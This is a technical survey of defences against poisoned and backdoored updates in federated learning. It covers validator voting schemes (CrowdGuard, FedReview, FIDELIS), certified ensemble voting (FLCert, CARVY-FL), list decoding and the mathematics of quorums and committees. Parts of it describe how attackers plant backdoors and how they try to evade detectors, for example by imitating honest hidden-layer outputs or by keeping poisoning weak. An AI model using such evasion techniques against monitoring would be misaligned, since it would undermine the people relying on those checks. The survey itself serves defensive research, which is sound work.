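In CrowdGuard, a method by Rieger and colleagues, every client in the round tests every other client's update for backdoors by looking inside the model. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each hidden layer passes its outputs to the next. An attacker can train a backdoored model to give normal answers on ordinary inputs, but the backdoor may still change the hidden layers' outputs.

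A validator runs its own examples through the global model and every client's model, recording the outputs of each layer. For each layer, it measures how far a client's model has moved from the global model. It does this with both Euclidean distance, which reflects the size of the change, and cosine distance, which reflects its direction. It then divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own model, which it assumes to be honest. If $r$ is this ratio, the score is

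$$h = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

A model whose outputs moved 1.2 times as far as the validator's own gets a score of 0.04, and one that moved three times as far gets 4. Squaring makes large differences stand out. The validator averages the scores over its examples of each class, separately for each layer.

This leaves a long list of scores for each model. The validator reduces each list to one number with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. It then looks for signs of poisoning in these numbers. Since most clients are honest, it assumes that the median belongs to an honest model. If all the models are honest, those above and below the median should lie at similar distances from it. The validator checks this in five ways:

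- a t-test compares the average distance on each side
- Levene's test compares how much the distances vary
- a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions
- a boxplot rule looks for individual outliers
- a second outlier rule looks for models more than three standard deviations from the mean

The three statistical tests use a significance level of 1%. If any of the five checks raises an alarm, the validator splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one as poisoned. It repeats the process on the remaining models until there are no more alarms, or until it would have to remove about half of all the models. Repetition helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because the poisoned models may not all fall into one cluster.

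The validator runs this analysis separately for each of the two kinds of distance and votes against any model that either analysis removed. It always votes for its own model. Its ballot is a list with a one or a zero for each client in the round.

### Why CrowdGuard does not use a plain majority

Rieger and colleagues point out that a plain majority vote has almost no margin for error when nearly half of the voters are malicious. Suppose 49 of 100 clients are malicious and all of them vote for a poisoned model. The other 51 can reject it only if they all vote against it. If one of them votes for it by mistake, the vote is tied at 50 to 50, and the server accepts the model because rejection needs a majority.

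CrowdGuard avoids this by comparing whole ballots in two steps, which Rieger and colleagues call stacked clustering. The server first divides the ballots into two groups by similarity and keeps the larger one. This removes attackers whose ballots differ greatly from the honest ones, such as those who accept every poisoned model and reject every honest one. The server then uses the most common ballot in the remaining group as the result for every model. A mistake on a single ballot therefore has no effect if enough other honest clients submit the correct ballot.

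To see what each step adds, Rieger and colleagues altered some of the votes from a test with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The table shows the missed attack rate. None of the rules rejected an honest model.

| Ballots | Plain majority | Grouping only | Most common ballot only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attackers accept everything; one honest client misses a poisoned model | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
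| Attackers accept everything; two honest clients each make such a mistake | 22% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| Two clients wrongly reject an honest model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Some attackers accept everything, the others reject everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the two steps works in cases where the other fails. If two honest clients make mistakes, only nine of the 11 honest ballots still match. The attackers also have nine identical ballots, so taking the most common ballot produces a tie. Grouping prevents this by removing the attackers' ballots before the count.

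A plain majority did badly only when honest mistakes coincided with a malicious share close to one half. With six malicious clients out of 20, it could have tolerated three honest mistakes about the same model. Stacked clustering requires many honest clients to submit exactly the same ballot. The experiment included at most two mistaken ballots. If most validators each made a different mistake, the most common ballot might come from only a few of them.

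### CrowdGuard's results

In the main test, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10, each with images of only one class. Nine were malicious and tried to plant the striped-background backdoor while keeping their models close to the global model. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned updates and none of the 11 honest ones. The table shows the combined model after one round.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Overall accuracy |
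|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| AUROR | 80% | 68.4% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate median | 0% | 10.0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

Krum selected a poisoned model, and AUROR identified none of the attackers. FoolsGold and the median stopped the backdoor but reduced the model to random guessing. Data this uneven are especially hard for methods that compare clients' updates, so the gap would probably be smaller with more even data.

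Rieger and colleagues also report no errors with 49 malicious clients out of 100, with several other ways of dividing the data, or when attackers planted two backdoors at once. When all 20 clients were honest and 40% of them shared the same main class, CrowdGuard rejected none of them. It failed only in the first round of training from a random starting point, when it accepted every poisoned model. It caught all the attackers from the next round on, and the backdoor did not persist.

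The adaptive attackers knew how the defence worked. Some trained their models to stay close to the global model's parameters, while others tried to imitate the hidden-layer outputs of an honest model. Another group used 10% poisoned data in one half and 30% in the other so that the two halves would look different. CrowdGuard caught them all, according to Rieger and colleagues, because attackers cannot prepare for data they have never seen, and a backdoor that is hidden too well becomes too weak to survive averaging.

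These results are strong, but they cover only two small image datasets, and every malicious client's own model had a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. The experiments do not include an attacker who adds a weak backdoor over many rounds. Each of that attacker's contributions might be small enough to escape the tests, although averaging might also remove it.

### Two simpler ways to vote on updates

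Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, ask validators for a ranking and a number. The server sends the updates to randomly chosen clients who did not train in that round. Each of these reviewers measures the loss of every updated model on its own data and ranks the models from worst to best. It also estimates how many are poisoned by counting those with a loss above

$$\operatorname{median}(\text{loss}) + \operatorname{median}\left(\lvert\text{loss} - \operatorname{median}(\text{loss})\rvert\right)$$

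The server takes the median of these estimates. If the median is three, each reviewer's three worst-ranked updates receive one vote each, and the server removes the three updates with the most votes.

In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. They reversed the average update and multiplied it by five when training, and ranked poisoned updates above honest ones when reviewing. The table shows accuracy after 100 rounds. Purchase-100 is a set of shopping records, and ARFED is a defence that removes outlying updates.

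| Dataset | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | ARFED | FedReview | FedReview, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.4% | 52.1% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST | 2.1% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 66.2% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| FEMNIST | 3.4% | 23.2% | 51.4% | 56.5% | 62.6% |

FedReview protected the model well, but against a crude attack that reverses an update and makes it five times larger. This greatly increases the loss, which is what reviewers measure. Zheng and colleagues chose this attack because Min-Max did little harm in their setup, even with no defence, when clients made five passes over their data per round. They report that FedReview also limits an attack designed against it, but give few details. They did not test backdoors.

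The formula for counting poisoned updates can also lead FedReview to reject honest ones. By definition, half of the losses lie further from the median than the typical deviation. If these are split evenly between the two sides, a quarter of the updates will be above the cutoff, and FedReview would reject about that many even when every client is honest. Accuracy without an attack was still about the same as with plain averaging, and slightly higher on three of the four datasets. Zheng and colleagues think this is because reviewers remove low-quality updates, but on non-IID data reviewers might also remove useful updates from unusual clients. For such data, reviewers test on a sample with equal numbers from each class, which kept accuracy without an attack within 2% to 4% of plain averaging in most settings.

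*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Clients vote twice. They first elect a "judge", a small model that detects unusual updates. Each client trains a candidate judge on 45 statistics describing how gradients behave during training on a public dataset. Clients then approve the candidates that correctly classify clean data as normal, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Encryption hides their individual votes. In the second vote, every client runs every update through the winning judge, and an update enters the global model only if it gets more than half of the votes.

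All honest clients apply the same judge to the same public data, so the vote on updates adds little evidence about poisoning and mainly prevents a minority from lying about the judge's verdict. A more serious weakness is that clients elect the judge by testing candidates only on clean data, so a malicious client could submit a judge that approves everything, and it would pass.

Carney and colleagues tested label flipping with photographs of cats and dogs. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and each relabelled 35% of its images. The judge detected roughly 95% to 100% of poisoned updates, apart from a drop in the fifth pass through the data, but its F1 score was only about 70% to 75%. Given that share of malicious clients, the score implies that the judge wrongly rejected roughly 20% to 30% of honest updates.

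The global model stayed above 98% accuracy when up to 35% of clients were malicious. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy under the same attack with no defence, particularly since training started from a model that could already recognise objects in photographs.

### Privacy and running costs

Kabir and colleagues measured the privacy risk by trying to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from what validators receive. They scored each reconstruction by how different it looked from the original, with 0 meaning identical. The best reconstructions from a single client's update scored between 0.09 and 0.13, close enough to reveal the image. The best from a group average scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and the images were unrecognisable. This is good evidence that blending protects privacy, at least against the one existing attack they tried. But k-means can produce a group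 with only one member, in which case the "average" is just that client's update.

CrowdGuard has to protect individual updates, so it relies on secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. Before sending a model, the server checks remotely that the client's enclave is running the right code. The server's part of the process also runs in an enclave, which clients check in the same way, so neither side can copy the models. Rieger and colleagues assume that the enclaves work as intended and do not consider attacks on the hardware.

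A malicious client can't change the code in an enclave, but it can still make the enclave produce a false vote by choosing the input data. CrowdGuard therefore needs stacked clustering as well as enclaves. FedReview sends individual updates to reviewers without enclaves or any comparable protection.

A CrowdGuard client took 29.5 seconds to test 20 models inside an enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without one and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. This is short compared with the time needed to train a model. Validation can take much longer if validators have to retrain the models they judge. *PoCQ* (2026), in which validators publish evidence that others can check, reports cutting validation time by 92% compared with one retraining method.

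Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle. BaFFLe's validators need about 20 earlier models, or around 200 megabytes for the 10-megabyte models in its experiments. Compression could reduce this to about 20 megabytes, and validators who took part recently need only the models they missed. The amount does not depend on the number of clients, whereas in CrowdGuard it grows with that number because each client downloads everyone else's model. At the same model size, each client would download 190 megabytes with 20 clients and almost a gigabyte with 100.

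Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for small groups of organisations, such as hospitals, that have powerful computers. In larger systems, the server could choose only some clients as validators, but most of those chosen might be malicious. FIDELIS also scales poorly because every client checks every update, so 150 clients would make 22,500 checks per round.

### Detecting a backdoor without the trigger

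Validators usually have no inputs that contain the trigger, so they can detect a backdoor only through its side effects on the model's behaviour on ordinary data. If a backdoored model behaved exactly like a clean one on all such data, no number of validators could tell them apart. Detection therefore depends on how large the side effects are and where they appear.

BaFFLe looks for signs of poisoning in the labels that the model predicts. This worked in its own tests, where one attacker replaced much of the global model at once. But an attacker has good reason to keep ordinary predictions unchanged, and Rieger and colleagues consider the reliance on predicted labels to be the method's main flaw.

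Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because a model can become less confident without changing its answer. Kabir and colleagues compared the two under label flipping. When validators reported changes in accuracy, the server accepted 26% of the poisoned blends and the model recognised only 25% of the targeted class. When they reported changes in loss, the server accepted none and the model recognised 89% of that class. In a separate backdoor test, accuracy also failed to separate poisoned blends from honest ones.

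Kabir and colleagues also found that stronger backdoors are easier to detect. Each poisoned image in a training batch replaces a clean one, so the model improves less on its normal task. In their backdoor test, attackers could get past FLShield only by poisoning very few of the 64 images in each batch. With fewer than eight poisoned images per batch, the backdoor did not work even under plain averaging. This suggests that attackers face a trade-off between avoiding detection and making the backdoor work, but they measured it for only one kind of backdoor. Attackers who trained their models to keep the loss low on clean data might do better.

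CrowdGuard's hidden-layer test is the hardest to evade on current evidence, since it also caught attackers who tried to imitate honest hidden-layer outputs. But there is no proof that it resists evasion, and those attackers could practise only on their own data. An attacker with data similar to the validators' would have a better chance of evading it.

Sometimes a few validators will happen to have the trigger in their data. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as a striped background, an honest client may have a photo that contains it and see the model misclassify it. Voting makes poor use of this discovery because, under BaFFLe's quorum of five, the server would still accept the model unless four other validators also objected.

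## Training several models and voting on each prediction

The defences described so far all try to produce one good global model, so a poisoned update that gets past them can affect every prediction. Another approach limits the damage when an attack succeeds. The server splits the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and has the models vote on each prediction. It doesn't need to find the malicious clients, and for many predictions it can prove that a given number of them could not change the result.

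### Why a wide margin is safe

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts each client in exactly one group. The server hashes the client's user ID to get an effectively random group number. Clients cannot change their IDs after registering, so they cannot choose their groups. Each group can train its model with any federated learning method, such as plain averaging or FLTrust. The server fixes the random choices in training beforehand, so a group without malicious clients always produces the same model, whatever happens in the other groups.

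Suppose that when everyone is honest, $v_y$ models vote for the winning label and $v_z$ for the runner-up. If $f$ clients turn malicious, they can spoil at most $f$ groups, because each client belongs to only one. At worst, every spoiled model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses $f$ votes and the runner-up gains $f$, so the margin shrinks by $2f$. The result cannot change if

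$$v_y - v_z > 2f$$

For example, suppose there are 20 groups, and 14 models vote for the right class, 4 for the runner-up and 2 for other classes.

| Malicious clients | Fewest votes for the right class | Most votes for the runner-up | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | Right class wins |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | Right class wins |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | Right class wins |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | Runner-up wins |

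The prediction is safe against four malicious clients. FLCert breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the prediction is also safe against five if that class is the correct one.

The same argument applies to votes the server has already received. If a label wins by 14 to 4 and at most four clients are malicious, the same label would have won if those clients had been honest.

The proof assumes attackers fully control every group they belong to, so it covers informed attacks, backdoors and attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the number of attackers the vote can tolerate depends on the number of groups, not the number of clients. Even a unanimous vote of 20 groups is certain to withstand only nine malicious clients. If those groups contained 1,000 clients, ten attackers (1% of the total) could force a tie by being assigned to ten different groups. Sybil identities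 count as separate clients, so one person with ten accounts could do the same.

### Certified accuracy

A prediction can be safe from attackers and still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test examples that the models classify correctly and by a wide enough margin:

$$\text{CA}(f) = \frac{\text{correct predictions that } f \text{ malicious clients cannot change}}{\text{all test examples}}$$

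With $f = 0$, this is ordinary accuracy. For larger $f$, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack by up to $f$ clients. Researchers can calculate it by training the models with honest clients and checking the margins, without simulating an attack.

For backdoors, Cao and colleagues used test examples that contain the trigger. They found similar certified accuracy with and without triggers, because a small trigger rarely affects a model that honest clients have trained.

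### From overlapping groups to separate ones

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, proposed the original version of this method, in which groups overlap. The server draws $g$ of the $K$ clients at random for each group, so one malicious client may be in several groups. The share of possible groups that contain at least one malicious client is

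$$s = 1 - \binom{K-f}{g} \Big/ \binom{K}{g}$$

A prediction is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, is greater than $2s$, where $s$ is the share of groups that contain an attacker. With 1,000 clients and groups of ten, 20 attackers are only 2% of the clients but appear in about 18% of the groups, so the winner needs a lead of about 37% of the vote.

Training a model for every possible group would be impossible, so the server trained 500 models and used them to estimate the vote shares. Using estimates added a risk of at most 0.1% that the guarantee was wrong for at least one test example. On handwritten digits, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and reached zero with 61. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client.

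FLCert's separate groups gave a certified accuracy of 81% on handwritten digits when 100 of 1,000 clients were malicious. Certified accuracy was at most 74% in a test with non-IID data. Much of the improvement came from using groups of about two clients instead of ten. When both versions used groups of that size, overlapping groups had lower certified accuracy against a few attackers but higher against many. Overlapping groups also need many models for a reliable estimate. With only 15 or 20 models, they could not guarantee any prediction against even one attacker.

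### What the extra models cost

With more groups, each model learns from less data. Cao and colleagues found that increasing the number of groups lowered accuracy when there was no attack but allowed the vote to tolerate more malicious clients.

Training several models does not have to mean more work for clients. With separate groups, each client helps to train only one model, and a model for a small group converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a model trained by all clients. When clients did the same amount of work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy on non-IID digits was 73%, one percentage point below the best result from longer training.

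The larger burden comes after training, because someone has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction. At 10 megabytes each, 500 models would take up 5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone. Compression would reduce the storage needed, and a server could run the models in parallel.

The extra models also help little against some attacks. In tests with existing attacks, a single model usually did as well as FLCert or better when there were few malicious clients, and FLCert did better when there were many. When FLTrust was the training method, both the single model and FLCert resisted the attacks. A server with a good trusted dataset would therefore gain a guarantee from the vote, but perhaps little practical protection against known attacks.

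### Choosing groups to widen the margin

Random groups work badly when each client has only a few classes. Suppose there are 100 clients, split evenly into five types, and each type holds two of the ten digits. A random group of five clients has about a 32% chance of including no client with a given digit. On average, six or seven of the 20 models would be trained without that digit and would vote for another one, which leaves a much narrower voting margin.

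*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by deliberately mixing clients with different types of data in each training group. Every client first trains the same starting model for one pass through its data and sends the update to the server. The server clusters similar updates to estimate which clients have similar data, then forms each training group from one client per cluster. The groups train with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for differences between clients' data.

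The experiments used the five types of client described above. With 50 training images per client, CARVY-FL and random grouping both had an accuracy of about 90% on handwritten digits without an attack. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients under CARVY-FL and two under random grouping, and above 60% with up to nine and three respectively. On clothing images, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as random grouping for similar certified accuracy. Grouping clients with similar data gave only 27% accuracy on digits even without an attack, because no model learned to tell all ten digits apart.

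The number of groups mattered as much as their composition. The next table gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients (higher is better), for digits with 500 training images per client.

| Groups | Average clients per group | CARVY-FL | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 419 | 335 |
| 20 | 5 | 853 | 413 |
| 25 | 4 | 706 | 372 |
| 50 | 2 | 220 | 245 |

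With 20 groups, every model trained on all ten digits, but with 50, each CARVY-FL model trained on only four, and the advantage over random grouping disappeared. CARVY-FL sets the number of groups automatically from the size of the largest cluster. It used 20 in every digit test, but in two of the four clothing settings, it misidentified the client types in one run out of ten and created 25 groups. Certified accuracy was lower in those runs, but still higher than with random groups.

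Nakada and colleagues also tested a scaling attack meant to plant a backdoor in the groups' models. With eight malicious clients, CARVY-FL reduced the backdoor's average success rate by about 50% on digits and 40% on clothing compared with random groups. With 10 or 11, it sometimes did worse than random groups. The experiment placed each of CARVY-FL's attackers in a separate group, so ten attackers controlled half of the votes, whereas random assignment put ten in 8.7 groups on average.

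More seriously, clients' updates determine the groups. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use its first update to influence which cluster it joins. This could also change which honest clients are grouped together elsewhere, so one attacker might affect several models, which the $2f$ argument does not account for. Strictly, CARVY-FL's certified accuracy applies only to attackers who behave honestly until the server has fixed the groups. Random assignment by user ID does not have this weakness.

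### Letting clients choose which model to train

*A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026) combines groups and prediction votes with tests on clients' own data. The server forms random, overlapping groups of clients, averages the models within each group, and sends every group's model to every client. Each client continues training from the model with the highest F1 score on its own validation data, even if it does not belong to the group that produced that model. After training, clients predict by majority vote of all the group models.

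With 50 clients learning to read handwritten digits, the method kept its F1 score above 0.8 even when 90% of clients were malicious, whether they labelled all their images as zeros or set every model parameter to zero. Krum, trimmed mean and the coordinate median reached that score only when at most 20% of clients were malicious. On movement data from 30 people's phones, when attackers set every parameter to zero, the method kept its score above 0.8 only with up to 50% of clients malicious. It did better than versions that lacked either the model choice or the final vote.

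The result with 90% malicious clients depends on the attackers choosing honestly among the group models. In the main tests, they poisoned their models but still continued from the best group model. When they deliberately chose the worst one, the system maintained its performance on digits only until about half of the clients were malicious.

Mazetto and Zarpelão argue that a majority vote should protect the system up to that point. But if 24 of 50 clients are malicious, only about 13% of random groups of three contain no attackers, so most of the voting models could be poisoned. The method's resistance must therefore depend partly on clients avoiding damaged models and partly on the attacks being fairly simple. The method also has no certificate like FLCert's. Poison can spread between groups once clients can adopt models from outside their own. The experiments did not include backdoors.

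### Voting with models that clients trained alone

Some organisations want to combine their models' predictions without training together. In *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025), each client keeps its own model. For each query, the server collects class probabilities from every client and combines them. Fewer than half of the clients may send false answers, and these may be different clients for each query.

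FLCert's training method does not work here because the server has no control over training. FLCert's counting argument would still hold if each client cast one vote, so with 17 clients, four of them malicious, a lead of more than eight votes would be safe. Using probabilities instead of votes shows how confident each model is. An attacker's influence is still limited because its probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one.

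The simplest robust version takes a trimmed mean of the probabilities for each class. Dhasade and colleagues prove that malicious clients cannot change the prediction that the average of all the honest answers would give if

$$\text{margin} \geq 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa K}{K-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{K-f}}\right)\sigma$$

The margin is the gap between the two most likely classes in that average, $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation between clients' probabilities for any class, and $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient. With 17 clients and four attackers, the margin must be at least 5.6 times $\sigma$. If the top two classes average 70% and 20%, $\sigma$ must be below about 9 percentage points. Clients with very different data will often disagree by more than that.

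They also train a small neural network to combine the answers. It processes each client's probabilities, takes a trimmed mean of the results and converts this into a prediction. Its training includes many simulated attacks. The table shows accuracy under the most harmful of six attacks, with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data (a Dirichlet α of 0.5). CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and AG-News contains news articles.

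| Dataset | Plain average | Best of three fixed robust rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

The trained network did much better on two of the three datasets, but the server needs labelled data to train it. In these experiments, the server kept 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. FLTrust needed only about 100 trusted examples.

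### Keeping a list when most clients may be malicious

A vote between group models fails when attackers control most of the groups. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a weaker guarantee. The server keeps a list of global models, and the method aims to ensure that at least one is good, without identifying which.

In each round, the server picks a random model from the list and sends it to a random client to train. It adds the trained model to the list, which temporarily grows from $q$ models to $q+1$. Every client then tests all the models on its own data and votes for the one with the lowest loss. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

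If $\gamma$ is the share of honest clients, the list must hold at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models. For example, if 40% of clients are honest, the list needs two models and each vote has three candidates. If all the honest clients vote for the best model, it gets at least 40% of the votes. To remove it, attackers would have to give each of the other two more than 40%, but they have only 60% of the votes.

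A model drawn at random from the list has at least a $1/q$ chance of being the good one. This minimum does not shrink as training continues, but it is only one in two when 40% of clients are honest, and one in five when 20% are. An honest client can improve its odds by testing the models on its own data. Training can also be slow, because a round is sure to help only if the server draws both the best model and an honest client. With 20% honest clients, the chance of this is at least one in 25.

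The convergence proof requires IID data, a bowl-shaped loss function and honest clients who can estimate each model's loss accurately. The server must also know a lower limit on the share of honest clients. If it overestimates this share, the list may be too short to protect the good model.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients and IID data. Malicious clients also attacked the vote by choosing the model with the highest loss. The table shows a simple model's accuracy on FEMNIST under the most harmful of six attacks. This model satisfies the proof's condition on the loss.

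| Malicious clients | Best of four other methods | LiD-FL |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 57% |
| 60% | 2% | 55% |
| 80% | 1% | 49% |

The four other methods were plain averaging, norm clipping, the coordinate median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). LiD-FL also did far better with a neural network, reaching 71% accuracy when 60% of clients were malicious, while none of the others exceeded 1% under their worst attack. However, LiD-FL's figures are for the most accurate model on its final list, which assumes the user picks the right one. LiD-FL was also less accurate against mild attacks, probably because it uses only one client's update per round. When 60% of clients sent Gaussian noise, plain averaging reached 62% on the simple model and LiD-FL reached 55%. None of the six attacks was a backdoor.

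## Setting how many votes are needed

When validators vote yes or no on an update, the server must decide how many yes votes to require. This quorum should depend on how many validators may lie and how often honest ones make mistakes. Raising the quorum blocks more poisoned updates but also rejects more honest ones.

### Calculating both errors

Suppose $V$ validators vote and the server accepts any update with at least $a$ yes votes. In the worst case, the $m$ liars among them vote for every poisoned update and against every honest one. An honest validator misses a poisoned update with probability $e$ and wrongly rejects an honest one with probability $r$. If honest validators make mistakes independently,

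$$P(\text{poison accepted}) = P\big(\text{Bin}(V-m,\,e) \geq a-m\big)$$

$$P(\text{honest update rejected}) = P\big(\text{Bin}(V-m,\,r) \geq V-m-a+1\big)$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of mistakes that $n$ validators make if each has probability $p$ of making one. The liars supply $m$ of the votes that a poisoned update needs, and honest mistakes have to supply the rest. An honest update has to get all its votes from honest validators.

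Suppose there are 20 validators, an update needs more than half of their votes (11) to be accepted, and each honest validator has a 5% chance of missing a poisoned update. If four validators lie to get a poisoned update accepted, seven of the 16 honest ones would also have to miss it, which happens about six times in a million. If nine lie, only two of the 11 honest validators have to miss it, and the update passes about 10% of the time.

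The next table varies the quorum and assumes that an honest validator wrongly rejects an honest update 10% of the time.

| Yes votes needed | 4 liars: poison accepted | 4 liars: honest update rejected | 9 liars: poison accepted | 9 liars: honest update rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.3% | under 0.001% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.006% | 100% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 0.05% | 43% | 30% |
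| 11 | 0.0006% | 0.3% | 10% | 69% |
| 13 | under 0.001% | 6.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 49% | under 0.001% | 100% |

With four liars, a quorum of 9, 10 or 11 keeps the rates of accepting poisoned updates and rejecting honest ones both below 1%. No quorum achieves this with nine liars, and a simple majority would then accept a tenth of the poisoned updates and reject more than two thirds of the honest ones. Andreina and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, where requiring five to seven reject votes out of ten kept both error rates low.

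The best choice also depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the quorum that minimises

$$P(\text{honest update rejected}) + \kappa\,P(\text{poison accepted})$$

$\kappa$ is the ratio of poisoned to honest updates, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a poisoned update than to reject an honest one. If one update in ten is poisoned and accepting it is 90 times worse, $\kappa$ is 10. With four liars, the best quorum is 10 votes. If accepting a poisoned update is 900 times worse, the best quorum rises to 11.

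The server also needs a rule for validators that do not reply. Requiring 11 yes votes out of 20 is the same as rejecting an update after 10 no votes only if everyone votes. Otherwise, a missing vote counts as a no under the first rule and as a yes under the second. Andreina and colleagues suggest accepting by default, which keeps training going but makes it easier for poisoned updates to pass when honest validators are offline.

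### Why one half is the limit

If honest validators never made mistakes, the quorum $a$ would only have to satisfy BaFFLe's condition, $m < a \leq V-m$, which is possible only if fewer than half of the validators lie.

Every way of counting equally weighted votes has this limit. When the votes split evenly, the server can't tell which half is honest, just as it can't when comparing updates. It needs other evidence, such as a trusted dataset or a reason to trust some voters more than others.

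Honest mistakes lower the limit further. For the right side to win on average in both kinds of vote, the quorum must lie between $m + e(V-m)$ and $(1-r)(V-m)$, which requires

$$\frac{m}{V} < \frac{1-e-r}{2-e-r}$$

With the error rates in the table, the limit is 46%. Nine liars out of 20 (45%) is just below it, but the vote is already useless because chance can easily tip a close result. If honest validators are right with probability $p$ on both kinds of update, the formula becomes $1 - 1/(2p)$, the same limit that Akoun and Meyer derived for sign votes.

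### Drawing a committee at random

A server that asks only a random committee of clients to vote saves time and bandwidth but risks drawing a malicious majority. If $M$ of $K$ clients are malicious and the server draws five, the probability is

$$P(\text{malicious majority}) = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{M}{i}\binom{K-M}{5-i} \Big/ \binom{K}{5}$$

If four of 20 clients are malicious, 496 of the 15,504 possible five-member committees (3.2%) have at least three malicious members. If eight are malicious, the share rises to 29.6%.

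Drawing a new committee every round gives the attacker more chances to get a majority. If each committee has a malicious majority with probability $c$, the chance of at least one in $T$ rounds is $1-(1-c)^T$. With four malicious clients out of 20 and a committee of five, this chance is 28% after 10 rounds and 96% after 100. With eight malicious clients, it exceeds 50% after two rounds.

| Committee size, from 20 clients | 4 malicious: one round | 4 malicious: at least once in 100 rounds | 8 malicious: one round | 8 malicious: at least once in 100 rounds |
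|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 96% | 29.6% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 52% | 25.1% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fixed committee and one redrawn each round give the same expected number of rounds with a malicious majority. The fixed committee has a 3.2% chance of a malicious majority, but if it has one, the malicious members control every round. Redrawing spreads the risk across rounds, which is better if later honest rounds can repair the damage. If a single poisoned round can plant a lasting backdoor, the server needs a committee large enough to make even one malicious majority unlikely during training.

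Azulay, Globerson and colleagues (2020), in *Holdout SGD*, calculate a sufficient size. If a share $s$ of clients is malicious, the chance of any malicious majority in $T$ rounds is below $\delta$ when the committee has at least

$$\frac{2(1+2s)}{(1-2s)^2}\,\ln\frac{T}{\delta}$$

members. For 100 rounds and a 1% risk, this gives 72 members if 20% of clients are malicious and 829 if 40% are. The formula is cautious. At 20%, a direct calculation shows that 31 members are enough, even in a very large population. But the steep rise as $s$ approaches one half is real.

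HoldOut SGD uses a stricter quorum than a majority. Each committee member tests the proposed updates on its own data and votes for the best fraction $1-s$ of them. The server averages the updates that get votes from at least a fraction $1-s$ of the committee. With 30 members and $s = 1/3$, an update needs 20 votes, so if ten members are liars, a poisoned update also needs votes from at least ten of the 20 honest members. Such a high quorum would normally let liars block honest updates easily, but here every member has to cast the same number of votes, so the liars must give some to honest updates once they have voted for all the poisoned ones.

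Azulay and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a third of them malicious, and committees of 12. The attackers sent updates like those in "A Little Is Enough", and malicious committee members voted for them. Accuracy fell by about 15%, compared with 50% for trimmed mean and over 65% for Krum. Committees of this size would have a malicious majority in about 50 of the 1,000 training rounds (5%), so the experiment falls well outside the method's guarantee. It suggests that training can survive occasional bad committees under an untargeted attack, but Azulay and colleagues did not test backdoors.

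Committee members can also be chosen by their past performance. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) argues that malicious clients can never take over if the first committee has an honest majority and each committee picks the best performers for the next. However, the same paper considers that malicious clients could behave well until they hold half of the seats, so choosing members by past performance doesn't rule out a malicious majority.

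### When honest validators make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that honest validators make mistakes independently. This is unlikely with non-IID data, since validators whose data lacks a rare class may all reject the same useful update. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) similarly warns that a useful but specialised update can reduce accuracy on shared test data. Validators with similar data are also likely to miss the same poisoned updates.

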